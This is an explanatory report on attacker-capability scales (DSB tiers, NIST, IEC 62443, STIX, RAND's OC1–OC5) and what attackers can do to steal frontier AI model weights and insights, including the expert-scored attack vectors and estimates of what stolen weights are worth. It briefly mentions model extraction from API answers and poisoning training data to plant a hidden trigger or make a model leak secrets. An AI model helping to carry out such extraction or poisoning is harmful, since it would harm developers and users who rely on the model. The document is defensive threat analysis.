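# Attacker Tiers and Threat Models for Frontier AI Developers

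## What are attacker tiers, and where did they come from?

An attacker tier is a rank on a scale of ability. Security analysts use such scales to describe how much skill, money, time and outside help an attacker has, so that defenders know what they have to withstand. Most of the scales come from outside AI, specifically the US military, federal risk management, industrial plants and the exchange of reports on hacking groups. Analysts now apply the same idea to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of their day.

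Ranking attackers is useful because their capabilities differ so widely. A lone hacker might download a list of leaked passwords and try them on a company's login page, hoping that an employee has reused one. This takes a few evenings. Soviet intelligence, by contrast, got altered parts into sixteen IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, describes the operation, which the Americans called Project GUNMAN. A bar inside each typewriter looked like the original part but sent almost every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Soviet officers had free access to the customs checkpoints and installed the devices there. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off, and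 even then about 25 engineers had to search for the change, working six days a week with X-ray equipment.

Whether a company is secure depends on who is attacking it. Asking employees for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, will stop most attempts to use leaked passwords, but it won't protect against a machine that someone tampered with during delivery. The Defense Science Board took a similar view of the Pentagon's systems. It thought good defence could hold off the weakest attackers, fixing known flaws would not be enough against the middle ones, and no defence would fully keep out the strongest, so the country would also have to deter them.

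### Capability, intent and opportunity

A threat actor is a person, group or institution that might attack. A threat model is a statement of what a company wants to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. A tier supplies only part of the "from whom", because whether an attack happens depends on the actor's capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the actor can do. Intent is what the actor wants and how much risk and expense it will accept to get it. Opportunity is an opening, such as an unrepaired flaw or an employee who is willing to talk.

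Strictly, a tier measures only an attacker's capability. A first-rate intelligence service poses little danger to a company it has no interest in, while a resentful employee with modest skills can be a serious threat because they are already inside the company.

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the reasoning step by step. Adversaries will not start an attack if they know it is beyond them, do not expect it to get them what they want, or are not aiming at that organisation. NIST calls the attacker's choice of victim "targeting". This is close to opportunity, but opportunity is the opening that the victim or the circumstances provide.

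Analysts define capability differently. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, counts opportunity as part of capability in its Cyber Prep method, along with resources, skill and knowledge. This makes sense for the most capable attackers, because they can create opportunities that weaker attackers mostly have to wait for. The Soviet state, for example, already controlled the customs checkpoints and used that control to create an opening.

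### Six tiers from the Defense Science Board

The Board sorted attackers by how they get the flaws they exploit. Those in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV can find new ones, including zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Those in Tiers V and VI create flaws in products that were sound before.

| Tier | What the attacker can do | The Board's example |
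| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Runs malicious code and attack plans that other people developed | Phishing email from an unknown sender |
| II | Builds its own tools, starting from publicly known flaws | Email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Finds and uses unknown malicious code, hides deep in the operating system, steals data to sell | None |
| IV | Works in organised, well-funded professional teams, criminal or state, that discover new flaws | The Flame virus |
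| V | Tampers with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery (states only) | Hardware modification, for Tiers V and VI together |
| VI | Combines hacking with all of a state's military and intelligence means, at scale | Project GUNMAN |

The tiers within each pair differ mostly in depth or size. Tier IV has larger and better organised teams than Tier III. A Tier VI state differs from a Tier V state partly in its use of spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and partly in how many such operations it can run at once. The Board estimated that the top two tiers required billions of dollars and years of work, and in 2013 it believed that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had those resources. At the bottom of the scale, ready-made attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000.

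These tiers are based on expert judgement. The Board searched commercial, academic and government work for a metric that would directly determine or predict how secure a system is, and found none. Its definitions also don't strictly follow the three-part scheme, since Tier III includes a motive (selling stolen data to other criminals) as well as a skill. Low-tier attackers are still a threat, since the Pentagon's own red teams (staff who attack its networks as a test) invariably got in with methods from Tiers I and II.

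### NIST's three separate scales

NIST's guide rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting on separate scales, whereas the Board partly mixed them. Each scale has five levels and the same bands of numbers from 0 to 100.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very High (96–100) | Very sophisticated, well-resourced; can generate openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | Destroy or severely impede a core function | One organisation, persistently, including its suppliers and partners |
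| High (80–95) | Sophisticated, with significant resources; multiple coordinated attacks | Undermine critical parts of a core function, now or later | One organisation, persistently, after reconnaissance |
| Moderate (21–79) | Moderate resources and expertise; multiple attacks | Obtain or alter specific sensitive information from a foothold inside | Particular high-value organisations, from public information |
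| Low (5–20) | Limited resources and expertise; a single successful attack | Obtain sensitive information, with no worry about detection | A class of organisations, as chances arise |
| Very Low (0–4) | Very limited resources and expertise | Disrupt or deface, with no worry about detection | Perhaps nobody in particular |

The numbers are less exact than they look. "Moderate" covers more than half of the range, and an assessor still has to decide how many people or dollars count as "significant resources". NIST offers the scales as examples for organisations to adapt and does not require anyone to use them.

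Keeping intent separate has an odd result for AI companies. Many of them most fear that someone will quietly copy their model weights, the numbers learned in training that hold a model's abilities. A foreign intelligence service that wants only to copy the weights undetected scores Moderate on NIST's intent scale, because NIST keeps the two highest levels for attackers who want to damage or obstruct the organisation's work. The same service could score Very High on both capability and targeting. An analyst who averaged the three scores, using the midpoint of each band, would get about 82 and rate the service High instead of Very High.

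### IEC 62443 and STIX

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the control systems that run factories, and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that the energy sector has adopted it too. Its security levels (SL) are levels of protection, and each one corresponds to a kind of attacker. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, an explanatory page for industrial engineers, has the wording. SL 0 means no particular protection. SL 1 is protection against "casual or coincidental violation". From SL 2 upwards the violation is intentional, and four properties of the attacker set the level:

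| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

Only resources and motivation separate SL 4 from SL 3. Motivation belongs to intent, so these levels do not measure capability alone, and an attacker with extended resources and little motivation has no obvious place among them. The bottom of the range also needs care. In the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), an industry certification body recommended SL 2 as the minimum because SL 1 covers only casual or coincidental access and misuse. (The research organisation RAND also uses the abbreviation SL, for the five levels of defence in its work on AI developers. The numbers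 do not correspond.)

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) has a different purpose, which is to give security teams a common format for exchanging descriptions of attacks and attackers. OASIS (2021), the standards body behind it, approved the current version, 2.1, in June 2021. A STIX record has one field for the type of actor, with twelve terms such as "criminal", "hacker" and "terrorist", and another for sophistication, with seven values: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. In section 6.11 of the older version 2.0, "none" describes a complete novice, and "strategic" describes an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce flaws, which is close to the Defense Science Board's Tier V.

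The STIX drafters sensibly recorded resources separately from skill, because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no money and an unskilled one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. The Board's six tiers cannot represent either case. However, Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that STIX values serve mainly as metadata for sharing intelligence and were not designed as a graded scale for calibrating a test.

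### One gang on four scales

Suppose a dozen skilled criminals find their own zero-days, break into companies in any industry that is profitable to attack, and sell what they steal. They are well funded but have no government backing.

On the Defense Science Board's scale, they belong in Tier IV, with the organised professional teams. Under NIST's wording, their capability is High, or Moderate if the assessor is strict about resources. Their intent is Moderate, since they want specific information and prefer to stay hidden, and their targeting is Low, because they are opportunistic. In STIX, their type is "criminal" and their sophistication is probably "innovator", the second-highest level. The STIX Project's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, an earlier version of the vocabulary, attributes most zero-day discoveries to innovators.

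IEC 62443 does not clearly place the gang at one level. Its means are sophisticated, which fits SL 3, but its skills are not specific to industrial control, which fits SL 2. Suppliers of industrial equipment also differ on whether such criminals belong at SL 2 or SL 3. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the typical SL 2 attacker as a cybercriminal or hacker and puts hacktivists and terrorists at SL 3. For PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, SL 3 attackers include experts who develop targeted attacks for profit. Both suppliers reserve SL 4 for governments.

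The Soviet service behind the typewriters would rank at or near the top of every scale: Tier VI, Very High capability, SL 4 and "strategic". The lone hacker with leaked passwords ranks near the bottom of every scale, but the numbers differ. The Board puts him in Tier I, while IEC 62443 calls for an SL 2 defence against him. The scales rank the extremes similarly but differ in the middle, where skill, money and motive do not rise together, so a tier number means little without the name of its scale.

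### What one number leaves out

Any single scale works only if each attacker can do everything that lower-ranked attackers can do, and more. Real groups may not fit this pattern. For example, group A might be excellent at hacking but have never recruited an insider, while group B has average hackers and a long record of bribing employees. Neither is stronger overall. Ranking each group by its best skill exaggerates A's ability to recruit insiders, ranking by the worst skill makes A look harmless, and averaging hides which kind of attack each group is best at, which a defender needs to know. A company with excellent software security and careless hiring should worry more about B, regardless of which group ranks higher.

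Zhang proposes replacing the single scale with six attributes of an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang designed them for judging who might misuse a released AI model, but the same reasoning applies to theft. Even with only three grades for each attribute, there would be 729 possible profiles, and no company can design and test a separate defence for each. This is probably why one-dimensional scales are still used. RAND (2024) combined funding, expertise, staff numbers, existing access and infrastructure into five tiers for AI developers, and openly accepted the loss of detail.

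Ranking institutions creates a different problem, because strong institutions often run simple operations. The Defense Science Board observed that higher-tier actors use the simplest method that will work, partly to avoid exposing their best techniques and partly to hide among ordinary attacks. If an intelligence service sends an AI company a crude phishing email, an analyst who ranks actors would call this a Tier VI event, though an ordinary mail filter may stop it. Ranking institutions can also understate a threat. States sometimes work through proxies, and the Board warned that a middling group may then have tools well above its own level.

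It is more exact to rank the operation by how many people work on it, for how long, and with what budget, tools and access. Those are properties of one attempt against one target, and a defender can design and test against them. RAND's tiers rank operations in this way. This approach also accounts for the limits on even a Tier VI state, which has a limited number of top teams and cannot send them against everyone.

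Ranking operations leaves open the hard question of how large an operation a given actor would mount against a given company. The Board expected strong attackers to try cheap methods first and use better ones if those failed. A company that has blocked a state's phishing emails has stopped a small operation, but it still does not know whether the state will pay for a larger one.

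## How does RAND's five-tier scale for AI developers work?

RAND's scale has five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each tier describes one operation against one target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets a rough limit for each tier on the people, time and money behind the operation. It also lists what the attacker has before the operation starts, such as hacking infrastructure or a way into the company.

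| Tier | People | Duration | Budget, up to | Existing infrastructure | Existing access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major | None for outsiders; an insider's own access |
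| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | The same state resources, plus access built over decades |

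The tier names are only illustrations. If a name and a definition conflict, the definition counts, so the same group can appear in more than one tier. The gang of a dozen skilled criminals from the previous section would be running an OC3 operation if it spent months on one AI company, but an OC2 operation if it sent the same attack to thousands of companies and waited to see which ones fell for it. A major intelligence service runs OC4 operations routinely and saves OC5 for the handful of targets that matter most to it.

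Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They give no source for this number in the definition, but elsewhere they report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A hundred OC4 operations at full size would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion, which a budget of that size could cover. However, the figures don't show how many of the 231 operations were close to that size, so the estimate is plausible but not proven. If it is right, an AI company shouldn't assume it is too minor a target for an OC4 operation, since a state that can run 100 a year doesn't have to save them for foreign governments and armies.

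### Two awkward places on the scale

An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. If a state put 300 people and $80 million into stealing one model, the operation would be too large for OC4 and would count as OC5, alongside operations that cost more than ten times as much. A company that knows it can stop OC4 operations cannot tell from the scale whether it would stop this one.

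RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and advises organisations to choose the tier that fits best, then adjust their defences where their own threats differ. This is fair, but adjusting requires some idea of what an $80 million state operation can do, which few private companies are likely to have. The budget gap between OC2 and OC3 is proportionally just as wide, from $10,000 to $1 million.

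OC3 is also awkward, because it puts outside gangs and insiders in one tier. A senior researcher who decides to copy the model weights may have little money and no hacking skill, but is already past most of the company's defences. Nevo and colleagues group the two because robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. They recommend measures against both for this tier.

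This makes sense for setting a budget, but OC3 doesn't describe any one attacker very well, because it combines the gang's hackers with the researcher's access. A single operation has both only when a gang bribes an employee.

### How the researchers scored the attacks

The scale would be of little use without an estimate of what each tier can actually do. To get one, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: six information security specialists from national security agencies, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two experts on insider threats. (Their conclusion gives the total as 31.)

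They then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
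- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers listed most of the vectors because they found evidence that someone had used them successfully. They also included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

The experts scored each vector for each tier from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding with that vector, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only the security that nearly every such company has. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume the company has that defence.

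"Success" here means getting closer to the model's weights, not necessarily stealing them. Running code that opens a path towards the weights would count, even if the attacker still needed several more steps, but running code on an office laptop with no useful permissions would not.

A score also reflects whether the weakness exists at the company, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The scores therefore include opportunity and intent as well as the capability that the tiers describe. This probably explains why military takeover scores only 2 for OC5. A leading military could seize an office building, but it would rarely be willing to do so to get a model.

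### What each tier can do

These are ten of the 38 vectors, with their scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days to draw on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
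| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation (training a model on another's outputs) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks, such as reading a device's stray signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even an amateur has about a 50 percent chance of making some progress by tricking an employee or attacking old software. The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, while getting an agent hired is realistic only for state-backed operations.

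A count across all 38 vectors gives a better picture of how the tiers differ:

| Number of vectors, out of 38 | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Scoring 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The biggest increase in the number of usable vectors comes at OC3, before any state is involved. Only one more vector becomes usable between OC4 and OC5, but the number with at least a 60 percent chance of success rises from 18 to 29. On these scores, OC5's main advantage is that it succeeds more reliably with vectors OC4 can already use.

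Nevo and colleagues single out eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their score table actually has nine that fit this description. The likely explanation is that they left out military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5. The other eight are:

- secret weaknesses that someone deliberately built into security algorithms, protocols or products
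- model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks
- getting past physical access controls, such as guarded or locked doors
- breaking into secure hardware
- armed break-ins
- getting a trained agent hired
- organisational leverage, for example making an investment in the company and later using it to force access

The list is useful in practice because half of its items involve buildings, weapons, secure hardware or people the company has hired, which a software security team may never have had to think about. For example, a company that has prepared only for criminals will have no particular reason to check who its investors are.

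One of the eight, model extraction, is open to question. It scores 1 for everyone below OC4, yet researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrices (one component of the weights) of some OpenAI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions the result and notes that experts had differed widely on how plausible such attacks were. The low score may still be right, because recovering one component is far from recovering a whole model, but an attacker clearly doesn't need a state's resources to begin.

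### How much the scores can bear

The scores loosely combine the opinions of experts. RAND's team started with the experts' estimates, sent draft scores back for comment over several rounds, and then held workshops where the experts could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not mathematical averages, and the researchers describe them as a conceptual "center of mass". Because the table gives each score as a single digit, readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or how many of them had a view.

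The researchers overruled experts only when evidence directly contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a tier that had already carried it out several times. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects scores that are too low. A lack of known successes can't show that a score is too high, because the attacks might be secret. A few known successes are also weak evidence of the odds of success unless we know how many attempts failed.

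The experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3, where public evidence is good. They differed much more on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, and on OC4 and OC5 in general. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and access to a large supply of zero-days. The table's estimates are therefore least certain for the attackers about whom companies most need outside advice. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the attacks specific to AI.

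Nevo and colleagues think the scores are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it. Many of their national security experts reported that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Capable states probably also have methods that no outside expert has thought of, and they can reuse tools they have already paid for, which makes each further attack cheaper. The scores for states also assume a foreign government working in secret, so they understate the threat to a company whose own government might use its powers against it.

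These are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the most important one. The scores also assume a victim with only ordinary defences, and a frontier AI developer with a serious security team should do better than that against most of the vectors. The scores are therefore better for comparing tiers than for estimating how likely a particular company is to lose its model.

A smaller caveat about the scores is that Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's web page about the report. Such companies gain when their customers take threats seriously, though the scores draw on a large panel and not on him alone. Another is that the scores date from 2024. The researchers marked seven vectors whose nature could change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific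 attacks. By late 2026, those seven scores need the most caution.

### From scores to security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand attackers in the tier of the same number. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

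The researchers started with a rule for assigning defences to security levels. For each attack vector, they found the lowest tier that scores above 1 and placed the defences against that vector in the security level with the same number. Individual zero-days first score above 1 at OC2, so defences against them begin at SL2. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it begin at SL3. Defences against trained agents who apply for jobs can wait until SL4.

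Nevo and colleagues used the rule as a starting point, then revised the lists with their experts to account for factors that are missed when attack vectors are considered one at a time, such as how defences work together and the need for a second layer when the first one fails. When advice conflicted, they looked for reasonable compromises rather than applying a formula.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states, which would make SL4 and SL5 a waste of money. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation, which would mean SL5 can't serve its purpose. The published levels are a middle position that respected specialists on both sides reject.

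Another weakness of the rule is that its cut-off treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although a 1 can mean up to a 20 percent chance of success. Even if that risk is tolerable for a single attempt, it may not be over many attempts.

### What happens when attackers try again

Suppose that one operation succeeds with probability 0.2, which is the top of the range for a score of 1. It fails with probability 0.8. If ten attackers try and their chances are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next, the probability that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

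1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

So a vector that the rule leaves out could succeed almost nine times out of ten in the worst case. Each score describes a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues warn that the overall chance of success rises when many operations of the same tier are likely.

The figure of 0.89 is probably too high for repeated attempts on the same company, because those attempts all meet the same defences and so are unlikely to be independent. A score of 1 is an estimate for an arbitrary company, and a 20 percent chance across all companies could arise in several ways. Every company might face the same risk on each attempt. Or one company in five might have a weakness that always lets the attack succeed, while the attack always fails against the other four. In that case, repeating the attack on the same company would not raise the chance of success.

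| Assumption about companies | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt has an independent 20 percent chance | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Half of companies are immune; at the rest each attempt has a 40 percent chance | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| One company in five is always vulnerable; the rest are immune | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three rows fit the same score. Attempts on the same company also affect each other. The company may notice the first attack and fix the weakness, making later attempts less likely to succeed, or the attacker may learn enough from a failure to do better next time. Attempts on ten different companies are closer to independent, though the companies often use the same software and suppliers.

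The table can't be used to calculate the probability of a complete theft, which usually requires several successful steps. If an attacker needs three steps, each with a 70 percent chance (a score of 4), the chance of completing all three is only about 34 percent, again assuming independence. But a company with many possible entry points gives the attacker several chances at each step. The researchers also acknowledge that their scores leave out attackers' skill at combining vectors.

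### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train) are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five tiers unchanged and asked what attackers in each tier could do to obtain these insights.

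They consulted 20 experts, half of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and held longer interviews with eight experts. The result was a list of 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to insights:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation
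- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it, for example with a hidden microphone
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

The researchers describe the other 38 as inherited from the 2024 report, but the two lists don't match exactly. The newer list omits password cracking and distillation, for example, and adds seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants. The rise from 38 to 44 therefore doesn't measure how much harder insights are to protect.

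The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat and rated it highly feasible at every tier, including OC1. This is a large change from 2024, when all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Much of the change comes from the difference between stealing weights and stealing insights. To steal weights through an employee, an outsider has to persuade that person to help move an enormous file out of a secure system. An insight may take only a few sentences to explain, and an employee may reveal it at a conference dinner to someone with no budget at all, without realising that it was secret.

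A company may therefore need different levels of protection for its weights and its insights. The researchers created a separate set of insight security levels, also numbered 1 to 5. They suggest that an organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

The 2026 scores need even more care than the 2024 scores because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the ratings in two different ways. In their methods, they say the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. Later, they say the experts rated each vector from 1 to 5. If the first description is right, a high score may mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that most attempts would succeed. It would be a mistake to treat the difference between a 2024 score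 and a 2026 score as a change in the threat.

A different panel of experts might also have rated the tiers' abilities somewhat higher or lower. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A different panel would probably still have worried about people, though, because researchers know the secrets and talk to each other.

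## What is worth stealing, and how much would an attacker spend?

Model weights get most of the attention, but attackers may also want other assets from an AI company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, lists four kinds of critical asset: the models, the research and software behind them, the inputs to training, and the models' outputs. It calls on companies to protect these from corruption and disruption as well as copying. Customer data and unreleased findings also belong on the list, and the value of each asset depends on who gets hold of it.

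| Asset | To a criminal thief | To a rival state | To a saboteur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Sale to a state; few other buyers | A frontier model to run without the developer's limits or monitoring | Publishing them ends the developer's exclusive hold on the product |
| Algorithmic insights | Sale to a competitor or a state | Better or cheaper training of every later model | Little |
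| Unreleased findings, such as new software flaws | Ways into other targets | The same, plus early knowledge of what a rival can do | Means for disruptive attacks elsewhere |
| Customer data | Extortion and fraud | Espionage and blackmail | A scandal that drives customers away |
| Control over training and deployment | Little, apart from extortion | Hidden weaknesses in a model that others rely on | Ruined training runs, corrupted models, outages |

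Unreleased findings are an easily overlooked target. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, pointed out that companies whose models search for software flaws now have a backlog of thousands of new ones. A thief could use that list without AI chips or AI researchers. The list would lose value as software owners patched the flaws, but patching can take a long time because some systems are hard to shut down and a faulty patch can crash them.

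Customer data is also becoming more revealing. Some people now record all their conversations so that an AI assistant can draw on them, and companies are writing down what only their engineers used to know so that AI agents can use it. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print advanced chips. Stolen blueprints are of limited use without the experience needed to keep such a machine running, but companies are now recording that experience in files.

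A saboteur values an asset by how much its loss or corruption would harm the victim, so the saboteur doesn't need the computing power to run a stolen model. Corrupting a model may not take many resources either. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

### Four ways to value stolen weights

One could value the weights at the cost of training a replacement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI costs, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million. That is about $2 for each of the 246 million chip-hours Epoch thinks the training took.

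However, the final training run is only the last step. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final runs of released models. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A competitor who already knows what works could skip much of this, so the cost of the final run is a fair estimate of what that competitor would spend to replace the model, but it is far too low for a newcomer. At the other extreme, OpenAI's whole research and development bill, including staff, was $19.18 billion in 2025, according to the technology news site TechSpot, but that paid for much more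 than one model.

A second approach is to value the months of lead the thief gains. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and Just Security, an online forum on security law, gives an average of seven months since 2023. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about $1.6 billion a month, seven months of research and development would cost $11.2 billion. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, or $18 million a month, so seven months at its rate would cost $126 million. Neither figure is clearly the right price, because the first is the cost of advancing the frontier by seven months and the second is what a smaller company spends following behind it.

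Estimates based on income vary just as widely. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Subtracting the $8.95 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure leaves $7.35 billion, but after all operating costs the company lost $693 million. Reports of its likely stock market value range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, though this also reflects its staff, customers and contracts, which a thief can't copy. Almost half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would be very unlikely to sell a stolen model.

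A thief might earn close to nothing from stolen model weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. A Chinese company would have more computing power, but China's market is smaller. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

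The last method, military or intelligence use, may matter most to a state and is the hardest to quantify. Lohn thinks leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. He also notes that in April 2026 outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. He gives no dollar value for either benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate the impact of stolen insights, and Banerjee offers only a guess, that other states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights.

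| Method | Value | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | $490 million | Training Grok 4 |
| Replacement | $19.2 billion | OpenAI's research and development in 2025 |
| Months of lead | $126 million | Seven months at Z.ai's rate, computing only |
| Months of lead | $11.2 billion | Seven months at OpenAI's rate |
| Income to the developer | $7.35 billion | Anthropic's half-year revenue minus computing and infrastructure |
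| Income to a thief | Possibly near zero | Public sale of access to a stolen model |
| Military or intelligence use | No good estimate | Banerjee guesses a sale price above $100 million |

Even without the near-zero case, the largest figure is about 150 times the smallest. Much of the gap comes from confusing the developer's potential loss with the attacker's potential gain. Only the attacker's gain is a guide to how much an attacker might be willing to spend, and it is usually the smaller of the two.

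### What lowers the value

Stolen weights are useless without computers to run them on, and how much computing power an attacker needs depends on the purpose. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price a million words cost less than $7, so a small team of hackers or analysts could afford to use a stolen model if it had suitable servers. Serving millions of customers or running thousands of AI researchers would take far more computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of global computing capacity at about 74 percent.

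The value of insights depends even more on who receives them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth something only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. An actor without these might still sell the recipe, or use it to fill one particular gap. To an actor with these resources, an insight can be worth more than any single model, because it improves every model trained afterwards.

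DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training models cheaply, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, and analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Someone who received the V3 recipe but had only $5.6 million probably could not have built the model.

Models also become outdated quickly. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind and keep giving away their models, anyone will be able to download a rough equivalent of today's best American model in about seven months. A thief who needs three months to put stolen weights to use would have only four months of advantage. A year-long operation to steal a model that is already on sale also makes little sense, since the model will be out of date by the time the attackers get in.

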